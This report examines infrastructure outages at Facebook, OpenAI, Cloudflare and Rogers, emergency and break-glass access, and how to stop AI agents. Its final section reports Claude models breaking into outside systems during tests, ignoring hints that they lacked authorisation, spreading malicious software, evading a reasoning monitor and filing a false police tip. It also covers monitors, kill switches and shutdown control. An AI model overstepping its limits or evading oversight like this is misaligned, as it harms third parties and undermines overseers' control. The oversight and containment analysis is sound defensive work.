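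Facebook defended its strict security by arguing that better everyday protection is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable argument for locked buildings and tamper-resistant routers, but it doesn't justify remote access that fails along with the main network, since a separate route can have equally strict controls. According to the Internet Society, the Canadian telecoms operator Rogers also lost its out-of-band network when its core routers failed, because the out-of-band network depended on the production network.

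### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request it uses to make the estimate. A database query generates a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by the company's chief executive, describes how this file stopped much of the network's traffic.

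At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query began returning duplicate entries, and the file grew past 200 features, the most that the core proxy, which handles customers' traffic, had room for. The model normally used about 60. The newer version of the proxy crashed when it read the file. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real visitors.

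| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | Engineers investigate Workers KV, a data store that is returning errors |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and Access, a login service, bypass the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the bot-detection file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the release of new files and finish testing an old one |
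| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, which was very unusual for an internal error. The database update was only partly complete, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one.

Cloudflare's status page also went down, although another company hosted it and it didn't depend on Cloudflare. This was a coincidence, but some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both Cloudflare and the page. An attack seemed more plausible because an internal fault at Cloudflare couldn't have explained both failures.

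Workers KV and Access both relied on the core proxy. Most people who tried to log in through Access failed until engineers began the bypass, although anyone already logged in could continue. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so its staff were affected too. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that security systems kept team members from tools they needed, and that circular dependencies made some internal systems unavailable. After expanding emergency access in 2026, Cloudflare wrote that only a handful of people had previously had it and that it had worked with few tools.

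Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard from 11:30 to 13:10. The dashboard itself mostly worked, but its login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Customers could make changes only if they were already logged in or had a token that let a program make them. They had trouble logging in again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the good file had gone out, because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard.

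Many customers couldn't move their websites to another supplier because they couldn't reach Cloudflare's dashboard or because Cloudflare also ran their DNS, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Some left temporarily, but they lost Cloudflare's filtering of malicious traffic. Aaron Turner of IANS Research advised them to check their logs for attackers who had got in during that time.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

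Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage with a kill switch, a tool for quickly disabling a faulty rule. To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, the company was increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers used the kill switch to turn off the tool's rules.

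The operators followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch before on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older version of the proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for its results and returned an error when it found none. The bug had been there for years, according to Cloudflare (2025).

The change spread within seconds, and from 08:47 UTC websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. A kill switch has to act quickly everywhere to be useful, which also means it can cause a global outage. After the November failure, Cloudflare had promised to release configuration changes gradually, but it hadn't finished the work.

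### Finding the cause and regaining access

| Outage | Time to find the cause | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 3 minutes after the first alerts | 80 minutes more for the first cluster, 4 hours 22 minutes for the last |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Not published; staff confirmed it on site | About 5 hours 20 minutes from the first route changes to renewed network activity |
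| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 hours 9 minutes after the first errors | 53 minutes more for most services, 3 hours 29 minutes for all |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | "Shortly after" the change | 24 minutes from the change to its reversal |

OpenAI's outage is the clearest example of a known fault that engineers couldn't repair. About 99% of the time between the first alerts and full recovery came after they had found the cause. The lockout doesn't explain all of that time, because some clusters were still impaired after engineers regained access, when many services tried to download files at once. The 80 minutes before the first cluster recovered are probably a better estimate of the delay the lockout caused, though engineers may have waited longer to get into other clusters.

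Emergency access would have been especially valuable in the first few minutes. The last clusters received the telemetry service at 3:20, so their stored addresses would have expired by about 3:40, when OpenAI says the effect on customers peaked. If engineers could have removed the service soon after 3:16, many programs might never have lost the addresses they needed.

Cloudflare's November outage is weaker evidence. Engineers restored Access at 13:05 but weren't confident about the cause until 13:37, so for most of the outage they had no known fix to apply. Losing their tools could have slowed the diagnosis, but false signs of an attack also slowed it, and Cloudflare doesn't say how much each contributed to the delay. Better access alone might not have shortened the outage much. The December outage may have been more like OpenAI's, since engineers found the fault soon after the change and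 Cloudflare says its security systems slowed the repair then too.

At Facebook, engineers needed access both to diagnose the failure and to repair it. Even if someone had guessed the cause within minutes, the company would still have had to get people to the routers.

A later incident at Meta shows how much a separate repair route can help. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs in a data centre. The bug made the scheduler stop programs that should have kept running, including the database that held the scheduler's own records. The scheduler then failed too, so engineers couldn't use it to undo the change.

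Meta had a separate set of tools, called Belljar, that could start programs without a working scheduler. Engineers used it to start a copy of the scheduler with the faulty code disabled, and then reversed the original change in the usual way. Meta had released the change gradually, so only one data centre failed. Engineers sent its users elsewhere while they worked, and most users had only a short interruption. This incident doesn't show how well Belljar would have worked in 2021, when the failure affected every data centre and the network itself.

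### Which dependencies engineers already knew about

OpenAI had known for years that monitoring could overload Kubernetes. Its *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes a research cluster that developed problems after it passed about 1,000 nodes, because monitoring programs were querying the API servers from every node. *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) says that the company tried to keep programs that run on every node from contacting the API servers. If each node needed updates, it recommended putting a caching service between the nodes and the API servers.

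But these posts were about research clusters. In 2021, research programs looked up each other's addresses only once, when a job started, so a control-plane failure would have been less likely to stop a running job. OpenAI's products, such as ChatGPT, had to look up addresses all the time. The company knew about the risk of overload, but it may not have realised that an overload would stop its live services as well as lock out its engineers.

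Cloudflare had an even clearer warning on 12 June 2025, when the storage behind Workers KV failed, partly because of an outage at another cloud provider. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) attributes customers' inability to log in to the dashboard partly to failures of Turnstile, Workers KV and Access. All three failed again in November. Even an emergency override for disconnecting WARP, Cloudflare's program for protecting employees' devices, didn't work in June, because it also needed Workers KV.

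After June, Cloudflare worked to make Workers KV's storage independent of any single provider and began making individual products less vulnerable to a Workers KV failure. Logins still depended on Workers KV in November, when requests to it failed at the proxy. Better storage couldn't have prevented that failure.

Facebook had practised for major failures by taking whole regions offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the backbone. Its engineers had programmed the DNS servers to withdraw their addresses. In its account, Facebook doesn't say whether anyone had foreseen that all the servers might do this at once, or that the out-of-band network could fail at the same time.

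Companies can also take a long time to fill a gap they know about. After the December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised break-glass access to its API servers. After its June 2025 outage, it reported that recovery had taken longer because it had no break-glass tool for quickly reconnecting its GPU servers to the network. The two tools do different jobs, so OpenAI may have kept its earlier promise.

### What is particular to AI companies

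Most of these are ordinary cloud engineering failures. Render, which hosts websites and other programs, had a DNS failure in 2022 much like the one Mauskop suspects at OpenAI. In May 2024, a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes. By then, Render had moved its DNS servers to other machines, and customers' programs kept running.

A Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the company's language-model services. But it found that the time engineers took to mitigate incidents differed greatly between these and other cloud services, so ordinary cloud outages may be a poor guide to repair times for AI services.

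AI companies do face some of these risks more often. They run unusually large clusters, where a request that would be harmless on a smaller cluster can overload the control plane. In 2021, OpenAI called a single cluster of 7,500 nodes rare. Machine-learning models that respond to attackers also need frequent updates. Cloudflare updated its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers quickly change tactics, but the file didn't go through the gradual checks it used for new software. The furniture retailer would take a similar risk if it sent new fraud rules to its assistant everywhere at once.

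Many AI companies also rent their data centres, so they may need another company to carry out part of a repair. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider caused error rates above 90% in ChatGPT and several other products, according to OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024). OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but switching to some of them required manual work by the provider. ChatGPT took more than seven hours to recover fully.

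An outage at an AI company can also disable its customers' incident-response agents, and an outage at Cloudflare can affect several AI companies at once. Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) reported that the November outage disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A Cloudflare customer who wanted an AI assistant's help moving a website to another provider could have lost access to the assistant and the Cloudflare dashboard at the same time.

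## Emergency access outside the normal system

During the OpenAI and Facebook outages, engineers couldn't reach machines that were still running. Companies can prepare for this with out-of-band access, which lets engineers manage a system without going through it or its normal network. They can also set up break-glass access, emergency permissions that bypass the usual login and approval steps. Engineers usually need both, because even with a working connection they need a login that the machine accepts.

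### The parts of an out-of-band route

Most servers contain a management processor, a small second computer with its own software. It works whenever the server has mains power, even if the server's operating system has crashed. An engineer who connects to it can see what the server would show on a screen, type commands, restart the machine or start it from a different disk. Some management processors share the server's network port instead of using their own. This saves a cable, but if that port or the switch it connects to fails, the engineer loses both the normal connection to the server and the emergency one.

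Routers and switches usually have a console port, which accepts typed commands even when the device's network settings are wrong. A console server connects by cable to many of these ports, so an engineer can reach all the devices remotely.

A management network links the console servers and management processors. If it has its own switches and cables, it can keep working when the main network fails. A firm can instead run both networks on shared equipment, configured to keep management traffic apart from customers' traffic. This is cheaper, but a crash in the shared equipment stops both networks.

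Staff outside the building need a way into the management network, and a connection from a second telecoms carrier can provide one when the first carrier fails. The firm has to check that the second carrier doesn't rent capacity from the first or run its cable through the same duct.

Emergency access can still depend on ordinary services. Engineers who normally find machines by name need a DNS server on the management network or a stored list of numeric addresses. Many systems also reject a certificate (a digital proof of identity) outside its valid dates, so a machine whose clock has reset may refuse a legitimate engineer. In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of a Google guide to building secure and reliable systems, Joyner, McCune and colleagues advise against repairs that depend on the time of day. They consider it safer to issue login keys without an expiry date than to turn off the checks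 on whether keys are valid. They also rule out emergency credentials that come from the usual single sign-on service, unless the firm has a simpler replacement for that service.

Google puts self-contained versions of critical services on racks around the world. In a global outage, at least some responders should be able to reach each rack, repair what they can and work outwards. They may not know where the need is greatest, and responders in different regions may make conflicting changes, but Joyner and colleagues think this approach could still speed up recovery considerably.

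In the US, control SC-37 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* covers out-of-band channels. These include direct access to a machine without a network, network paths physically separate from those that carry operational traffic, and non-electronic routes such as the post. The control covers using these channels to deliver items such as credentials, backups, configuration changes and security updates, and each organisation chooses what to send and how. A later NIST release (2025) focuses on software updates and patches.

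SC-37 is optional for most organisations. CSF Tools' *SC-37* shows that it isn't in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, the sets of controls organisations start from. NIST reasons that a compromise of the ordinary channel won't affect an out-of-band one, but this is true only if the two are as separate as the organisation believes.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

The Canadian operator Rogers lost its management network along with its main network. Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, published the summary of an independent review by Xona Partners, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The review relies mainly on information from Rogers.

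Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. While tidying up the settings of some routers that feed the core, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. Rogers hadn't set a limit on how much the core routers would accept, so they took in far more than they could process and crashed within minutes.

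The company originally rated the upgrade high risk. Because the earlier phases had gone well, its risk-assessment algorithm downgraded the sixth phase to low risk, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval.

The outage began at 4:58 a.m. on 8 July and lasted until 7:00 a.m. the next day. More than 12 million customers, including the payment network Interac, lost service, and calls to 9-1-1 failed.

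Rogers employees working remotely couldn't get into the management network because it depended on the core network. Rogers also had no connection from another carrier to its network operations centre or other critical remote sites, so it had to send people to the routers. Staff relied on Rogers phone and internet connections to talk to each other, and these had failed too, so the company sent SIM cards from other mobile operators to its sites.

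Engineers at Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, more than half of the outage. At first, they couldn't read the error logs on the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, so the engineers didn't know which one to undo. Xona Partners found that poor access, poor communication and missing information all slowed the recovery, but the summary gives no estimate of the delay each one caused. At Rogers, unlike at OpenAI, the lack of access delayed the diagnosis as well as the repair.

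Afterwards, Rogers built a physically and logically separate management network and added connections from other carriers to its operations centre and critical sites. It also gave everyone on its incident-response and crisis teams a backup means of communication from another provider, which almost any company could afford to do.

Rogers also decided to give its mobile and fixed-line services separate cores, so that one failure wouldn't stop both. This work was unfinished in July 2024, when the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* required a progress report within a year. Even with separate cores, engineers would still need a way to reach whichever one had failed.

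### Break-glass accounts

A mobile outage like Rogers's can also lock out administrators at other companies if they receive their login codes by phone. Microsoft lists this among the reasons to have emergency accounts for Entra, its login service. It also lists a circular dependency in approvals. Some firms require another person's approval before administrators can activate their privileges. If no approver has been named, Entra defaults to administrators whose privileges are already active, so if there are none, nobody can approve a request.

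Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with the highest administrative role permanently active. They shouldn't depend on an outside login provider or any employee's phone. They should use a different login method from administrators' usual one, preferably a passkey on a hardware security key. Firms should exempt the accounts from policies that could block them in an emergency, and keep the keys in fireproof safes in separate places. In older guidance, Microsoft described customers who split a password into two or three parts on separate pieces of paper.

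Official guidance differs on who should hold the credentials. Microsoft wants several administrators to have access to them. The Australian government's *Identity and access management* (2026) says each account should have one custodian, who should be the only person to know its credentials. If anyone else uses them, the custodian should change and retest them. Having one custodian makes misuse easier to trace, but the firm needs another account with a different custodian in case the first custodian is unreachable.

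An account that nobody uses can expire without anyone noticing, so Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts have credentials that don't expire and be exempt from any automatic clean-up of unused accounts. The Australian guidelines include a general rule that disables privileged access after 45 days without use. If a firm applied this rule to an emergency account that staff used only for a test every 90 days, the account would be unusable about half the time.

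Joyner and colleagues are less absolute about expiry. They accept that emergency credentials may need to outlast any outage the firm expects, despite the extra security risk, and warn that an outage may start just before the credentials expire. Suppose a firm issues week-long credentials once a week. If a 26-hour outage like Rogers's begins at a random time, the credentials have about a 15% chance of expiring before it ends. If the firm issues new week-long credentials every day, the newest set will always have at least six days left.

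Microsoft recommends that every use of an emergency account trigger an alert to other administrators and a later review. The Australian guidelines require central logging but warn that the system may not record what someone does with such an account, or may not show who did it. Staff therefore have to write down who used the account, why, and what they changed. If an outage stops central logging, these notes may be the only record.

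Microsoft recommends testing emergency access accounts at least every 90 days and whenever relevant staff change. The Australian guidelines require a test when a firm first sets up emergency access and after each fundamental change to its infrastructure. Microsoft's schedule seems safer, because small changes can also break an account. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that firms that skip tests may discover in a crisis that a credential has expired, an account no longer works or its alarm is broken.

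### Cloudflare's reform

After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare expanded its emergency access as part of a wider reliability programme, which it completed in spring 2026. The company first audited the tools that its engineers need to see what is happening, find faults and change live systems. It then created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, with emergency scripts and proxies to support them. (A proxy here is a server that passes an engineer's commands on to another system.)

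Small teams at Cloudflare practised with the new routes before the company held a drill across its engineering department, with more than 200 staff, on 7 April 2026. Automation keeps the routes working between drills, but the company wanted engineers to be familiar with them before having to use them under pressure. It also set up a dedicated team to work alongside responders and keep customers informed.

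This order makes sense because a company can't build backup access to a tool it doesn't know it needs. But the evidence that the reform works is still limited, because Cloudflare hasn't published how long tasks took in the drill or which routes failed, and a planned exercise can't reproduce every part of a real outage. Reliability work can also cause failures. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to another Cloudflare outage during the programme.

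Joyner and colleagues warn that people under stress make mistakes with tools they rarely use. For urgent software releases, they recommend running the normal release system faster, so that staff rely on a system they use every day. But a normal tool may share the fault that caused the emergency. A reasonable compromise is to keep the commands the same and change only the route and the login, so engineers have less to learn.

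### The security cost

The main objection to emergency access is that intruders and dishonest employees can use it too. A typical emergency account has the highest privileges and is exempt from some of the usual checks. Joyner and colleagues warn against special accounts that bypass the systems for cancelling credentials, because an attacker who captured such an account might make all those systems ineffective. A management processor is also a valuable target, since whoever controls it can restart the server or replace its operating system.

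One reply is to require more than one person. Suppose five people hold keys. Each has an 80% chance of being reachable in an emergency, and a 1% chance each year of misusing the key or losing it to an attacker. If these chances are independent, the number of people required has a large effect:

| Key holders required | Chance that enough are reachable | Yearly chance that enough keys are in the wrong hands |
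|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.001% |

Requiring two people for emergency access makes misuse about 50 times less likely and only slightly reduces the chance of getting in. The real figures would probably be worse, because a phone outage can make all five people unreachable at once, and a trick that works on one person may work on another.

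The remaining risk is worth taking only if the damage an intruder could do is small enough. In the earlier downtime example, a 60-minute manual procedure saved almost 11 hours a year. If that procedure needs emergency access and one person can open it, the access is worthwhile only if a break-in would do less harm than about 220 hours of downtime. If two people are needed to open it, the threshold rises to about 11,000 hours. A firm can also limit the damage by restricting some emergency credentials to a single action, such as switching a service off.

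Hardware keys protect against remote attackers, because an employee who falls for a fake login page can't give away the secret inside the key. They don't stop an insider who knows the combination of the safe where the keys are kept. Microsoft recommends changing the combination regularly and whenever someone with access leaves.

Alarms that alert staff when someone uses emergency access can shorten misuse but not prevent it, and they may depend on the system that failed. Microsoft's example uses Azure Monitor, part of its own cloud, to send emails and text messages when someone logs in to an emergency account. During an Azure outage, those messages might arrive late or not at all. A guard who checks a numbered seal on the safe would still be able to tell that someone had taken the key.

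A separate route also helps against intruders, which the objection overlooks. *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), which covers the Australian government's security rules, recommends that staff coordinate the repair on trusted systems separate from the compromised one. Otherwise the intruder may read the repair team's messages. Facebook was right that strong everyday security can justify a slower recovery, but a firm with no separate route may also be slower to remove an attacker.

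### A minimal kit for an AI operator

The furniture retailer doesn't own any servers, so it can't install management processors or console servers. Nor can it repair its model provider, P. Its kit needs to let staff switch the assistant off, cancel its permission to issue refunds, restore earlier instructions and connect a substitute. It could be quite small:

| Item | What the retailer keeps | What it should not need |
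|---|---|---|
| Runbook | Printed steps, the expected result of each step and phone numbers | An online document behind the company login |
| Manual commands | The exact text to type and the addresses to use | A model to write or explain the commands |
| Scripts | Short programs with fixed rules, stored on two laptops with everything they need to run | Downloads, update checks or calls to P |
| Logs | Recent conversations, refunds and configuration changes on a disk that the retailer controls | P's dashboard or the usual log service |
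| Access | Hardware keys in two places and phones on a second carrier | The usual login provider |

One script might turn off the refund permission, read the setting back and print whether the change worked. It should also write each action to a local file, so the retailer has a record if central logging is down. Such a script does the same thing whenever it starts with the same inputs, so a successful drill in April is good evidence that it will work in November, as long as the refund system hasn't changed. NIST also describes running important programs from read-only media, which would prevent an intruder or a faulty agent from altering the scripts.

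The runbook should include a copy of the retailer's list of AI agents. The Australian guidelines recommend a register that records each agent's owner, credentials, tools and permissions. Without an offline copy, staff might not know which credentials to cancel when an agent misbehaves.

No step in the kit should call a model, even one from a second provider, because any model may be unavailable, refuse the request or give a wrong answer. A provider can also update its model between a drill and an emergency, so the drill would be weaker evidence that the kit will work.

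Security is another reason to keep emergency credentials away from models. If a model can use them, anyone who can put text into the logs it reads, such as a customer sending a message, may be able to influence what it does with an account that is exempt from the normal checks.

The best argument for including a model in the kit is speed. The retailer could run an open-weight model itself, as Hugging Face did, to help search the logs, but staff should be able to finish every essential step without it. The kit may be worse at diagnosis as a result, which is acceptable if its main purpose is to stop the harm and restore a basic service.

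A model can still help prepare the kit, but a person should check any scripts it writes against the real system, because the scripts may repeat a mistake in the product. The retailer also needs a way to release an urgent fix without its AI code reviewer, since an outage at the reviewer's provider could otherwise block the fix.

A model provider needs a larger kit because it has to repair the servers that run the model. When OpenAI's GPU servers lost their network connection in June 2025, management processors with their own network ports could in principle have given engineers another way in. But a provider that rents its servers may have to rely on the cloud company to use those processors. The provider should settle in advance who will do this work, how to reach them and how they will confirm that a request is genuine.

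Printed instructions go out of date, and their author may leave out steps that seem obvious. Joyner and colleagues recommend checking that recovery instructions are easy to follow. To check this, the retailer could give the kit to an engineer who didn't write the instructions, block that engineer's access to P and the company login, and ask them to switch off a test copy of the assistant.

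## Stopping an AI agent that can reach its own controls

The furniture retailer can switch its assistant off with a short script because the assistant does little besides answer questions and issue refunds. An agent that can change servers, log files and login settings is harder to stop because it may alter the tools staff would use to stop it. This can happen by accident. An agent clearing space on a full disk could delete the logs, and one repairing failed logins could reissue a credential that staff had just cancelled.

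### Five ways to stop an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model and runs the commands it writes. The table lists the measures from most to least dependent on the agent. The speeds are rough, and a firm should measure its own.

| Measure | Who can do it, and through what | Speed | What else it stops | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
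| Tell the agent to stop | Anyone who can message it, through the model | When the model next reads its messages | Nothing | Anything the agent can still alter |
| Cancel its task | The agent's operator, through the harness | Seconds | Other work in the same task | Temporary files, if the harness deletes them |
| Revoke its credentials | An administrator, through the login system or the service that issued them | Seconds to an hour or more | Other programs that share them | Little |
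| Cut its network access | A network engineer, through a firewall or the cloud's control plane | Seconds to minutes | Everything else on the same connection | Logs that the machine hasn't yet sent |
| Halt the model's servers | The model provider, or a firm that runs its own model | Minutes | Every other user of those servers | Anything held only in memory |

A stop message takes effect only when the model reads it, so a command that is already deleting files may finish first. The model also has to comply. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Researchers re-ran three of the incidents from partway through and changed the evidence the models saw. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 considerably less likely to continue. Claude Mythos 5 stopped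 only when it saw unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An internal research model that had stopped by itself during the actual incident carried on in most of the re-runs. A direct order might work better than changing the evidence, but staff shouldn't rely on it.

Cancelling the task doesn't require the model's cooperation, because the harness stops calling the model. But cancelling doesn't stop anything the agent has already started, such as a scheduled job or a program on another machine. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and cancelling its task wouldn't have removed those copies. The agent also needs a way to end its own task. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort the exercise.

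Revoking an agent's credentials takes effect at the system the agent is acting on, so it can work even if operators have lost control of the harness. If that system looks up each credential on every request, access ends within seconds. If it accepts a signed token until the token expires, access may continue for an hour. Suppose the retailer's assistant is issuing ten wrong refunds a minute, averaging $80 each. An hour's delay would cost $48,000, compared with $4,000 if tokens lasted five minutes.

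Staff have to revoke every credential that the agent could have read, including any they never meant to give it, like the token that PocketOS's agent found. Mythos 5 got into a company's database with credentials that had leaked from one of the 15 systems. But if the retailer's assistant and its three recovery tools all call P with the same key, cancelling that key disables the tools too. Giving each one its own key avoids this and takes almost no effort.

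Cutting off the agent's machine from the network stops the agent from using credentials that staff don't know about. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so staff may also have to close the existing ones. The machine can no longer send out its logs, so staff must collect them from the machine itself, where the agent's programs may still be running. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, staff can pause the virtual machine and copy its memory and disk, which preserves much more evidence than deleting it.

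Only the provider can halt a model that it hosts, and halting it affects every customer. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' use of Claude Fable 5. The order also affected Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all its customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). Halting a model would be far too broad a response to a fault in one retailer's assistant, but it makes more sense when the model is dangerous wherever it runs. However, no provider can halt the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

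In an emergency, staff don't have to try these measures in order. The retailer should first revoke the assistant's permission to issue refunds, which stops the harm and leaves the assistant able to answer questions.

### Keeping credentials and logs out of the agent's reach

None of this works for long if the agent can undo it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), applies the 1970s security principle that no program should be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

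A firm can follow this principle by putting a gateway between the agent and the systems it uses. To issue a refund, the retailer's assistant sends a request to the gateway, which checks the request against fixed rules, adds the credential, passes it on and records the result. The assistant never receives the credential, so it can't copy it or use it elsewhere, and staff can stop all refunds by changing one setting. Google's AI Operator sends its proposed repairs through a separate program of this kind. The gateway needs its own administrators and login, because an agent that could edit the rules could restore its own access.

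The gateway should also write the log. If the agent writes the entries, it can omit or misreport events, even if it can't delete anything afterwards. To reveal later changes, each entry can include a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash, so the firm has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

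Nadella wants firms to be able to reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's own account. Anthropic found good evidence of the need for this when it tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Another set of monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

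Claude didn't try to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, so better-protected logs wouldn't have changed what happened. The reasons to protect them are accidents, intruders who take over an agent, and the possibility that a later model will behave differently.

### Containment failures in 2026

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open.

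According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on that configuration to contain the models. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some records. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Since Claude was checking the work of other Claude models, it may have shared some of their blind spots.

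A correctly configured environment wouldn't have prevented every case. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access for its cybersecurity test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

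After the first disclosures, Anthropic added a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to escape from a test environment. It blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to keep API keys outside the test environment and, by default, to let that environment connect only to the model. It tells them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

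The classifier adds a dependency of its own. If it breaks, the harness must either block every command or let them all through. Blocking everything is the better choice in a test, but on a live service it would cause an outage whenever the classifier broke.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, in which models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and their own tools. Anthropic considered these much less serious than the earlier incidents and said their real-world impact was minimal.

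On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while making up and carrying out practice tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

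The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police described this as a two-month delay and called it unacceptable. A record had existed since July, so better logs wouldn't have helped unless someone had also read them sooner.

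Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This blunt measure works even when nobody has predicted what a model will try next. But while access is off, the company can't use its internal evaluations to study how a model behaves on the live internet.

### Who should hold the stop control

One approach is to train models to accept being stopped. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct to guide its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) explains that models would have to accept shutdown and leave a task unfinished if they could complete it only by getting around a rule. This could make a stop message more reliable,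 but Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and the stop would still depend on the model obeying it.

Nadella would give control to the organisation that uses the model. He argues that firms should treat models as insider risks, like employees with powerful access, because either can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. The firm should decide what a model can reach, and an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down during a task. He also thinks a provider's assurances don't relieve the firm of this responsibility. Microsoft sells login and security software, so it stands to gain if firms agree. Still, Anthropic's four incidents support his argument. The models' judgement failed, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all of them.

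The EU's AI Act (2024) divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, between providers and the organisations that use the systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or bring them to a safe halt, for example with a stop button. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The retailer's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

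Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Firms should check which date now applies to their system. Article 14 doesn't specify how the stop command must reach the agent. A stop button that sends its signal through the agent's own harness might meet the requirement as written but fail when the harness fails.

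Stopping an agent should take fewer people than restarting it. One on-call engineer should be able to stop the retailer's assistant, using break-glass access if the normal login is down, but restarting it should require a second person's approval.

### When stopping does harm

Some stops are hard to reverse. If someone switches off a recovery team's agent while it is halfway through moving a database, the team has to work out what the agent had finished. Doctors at a hospital that relies on a model to summarise patients' records have to manage without the summaries if the model is switched off.

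Narrow measures avoid much of this harm. Revoking one agent's permission to make changes doesn't affect a hospital that uses the same model, but halting the model's servers does. The provider may not know what each customer uses the model for, so it can't easily judge in advance how much damage a halt would do.

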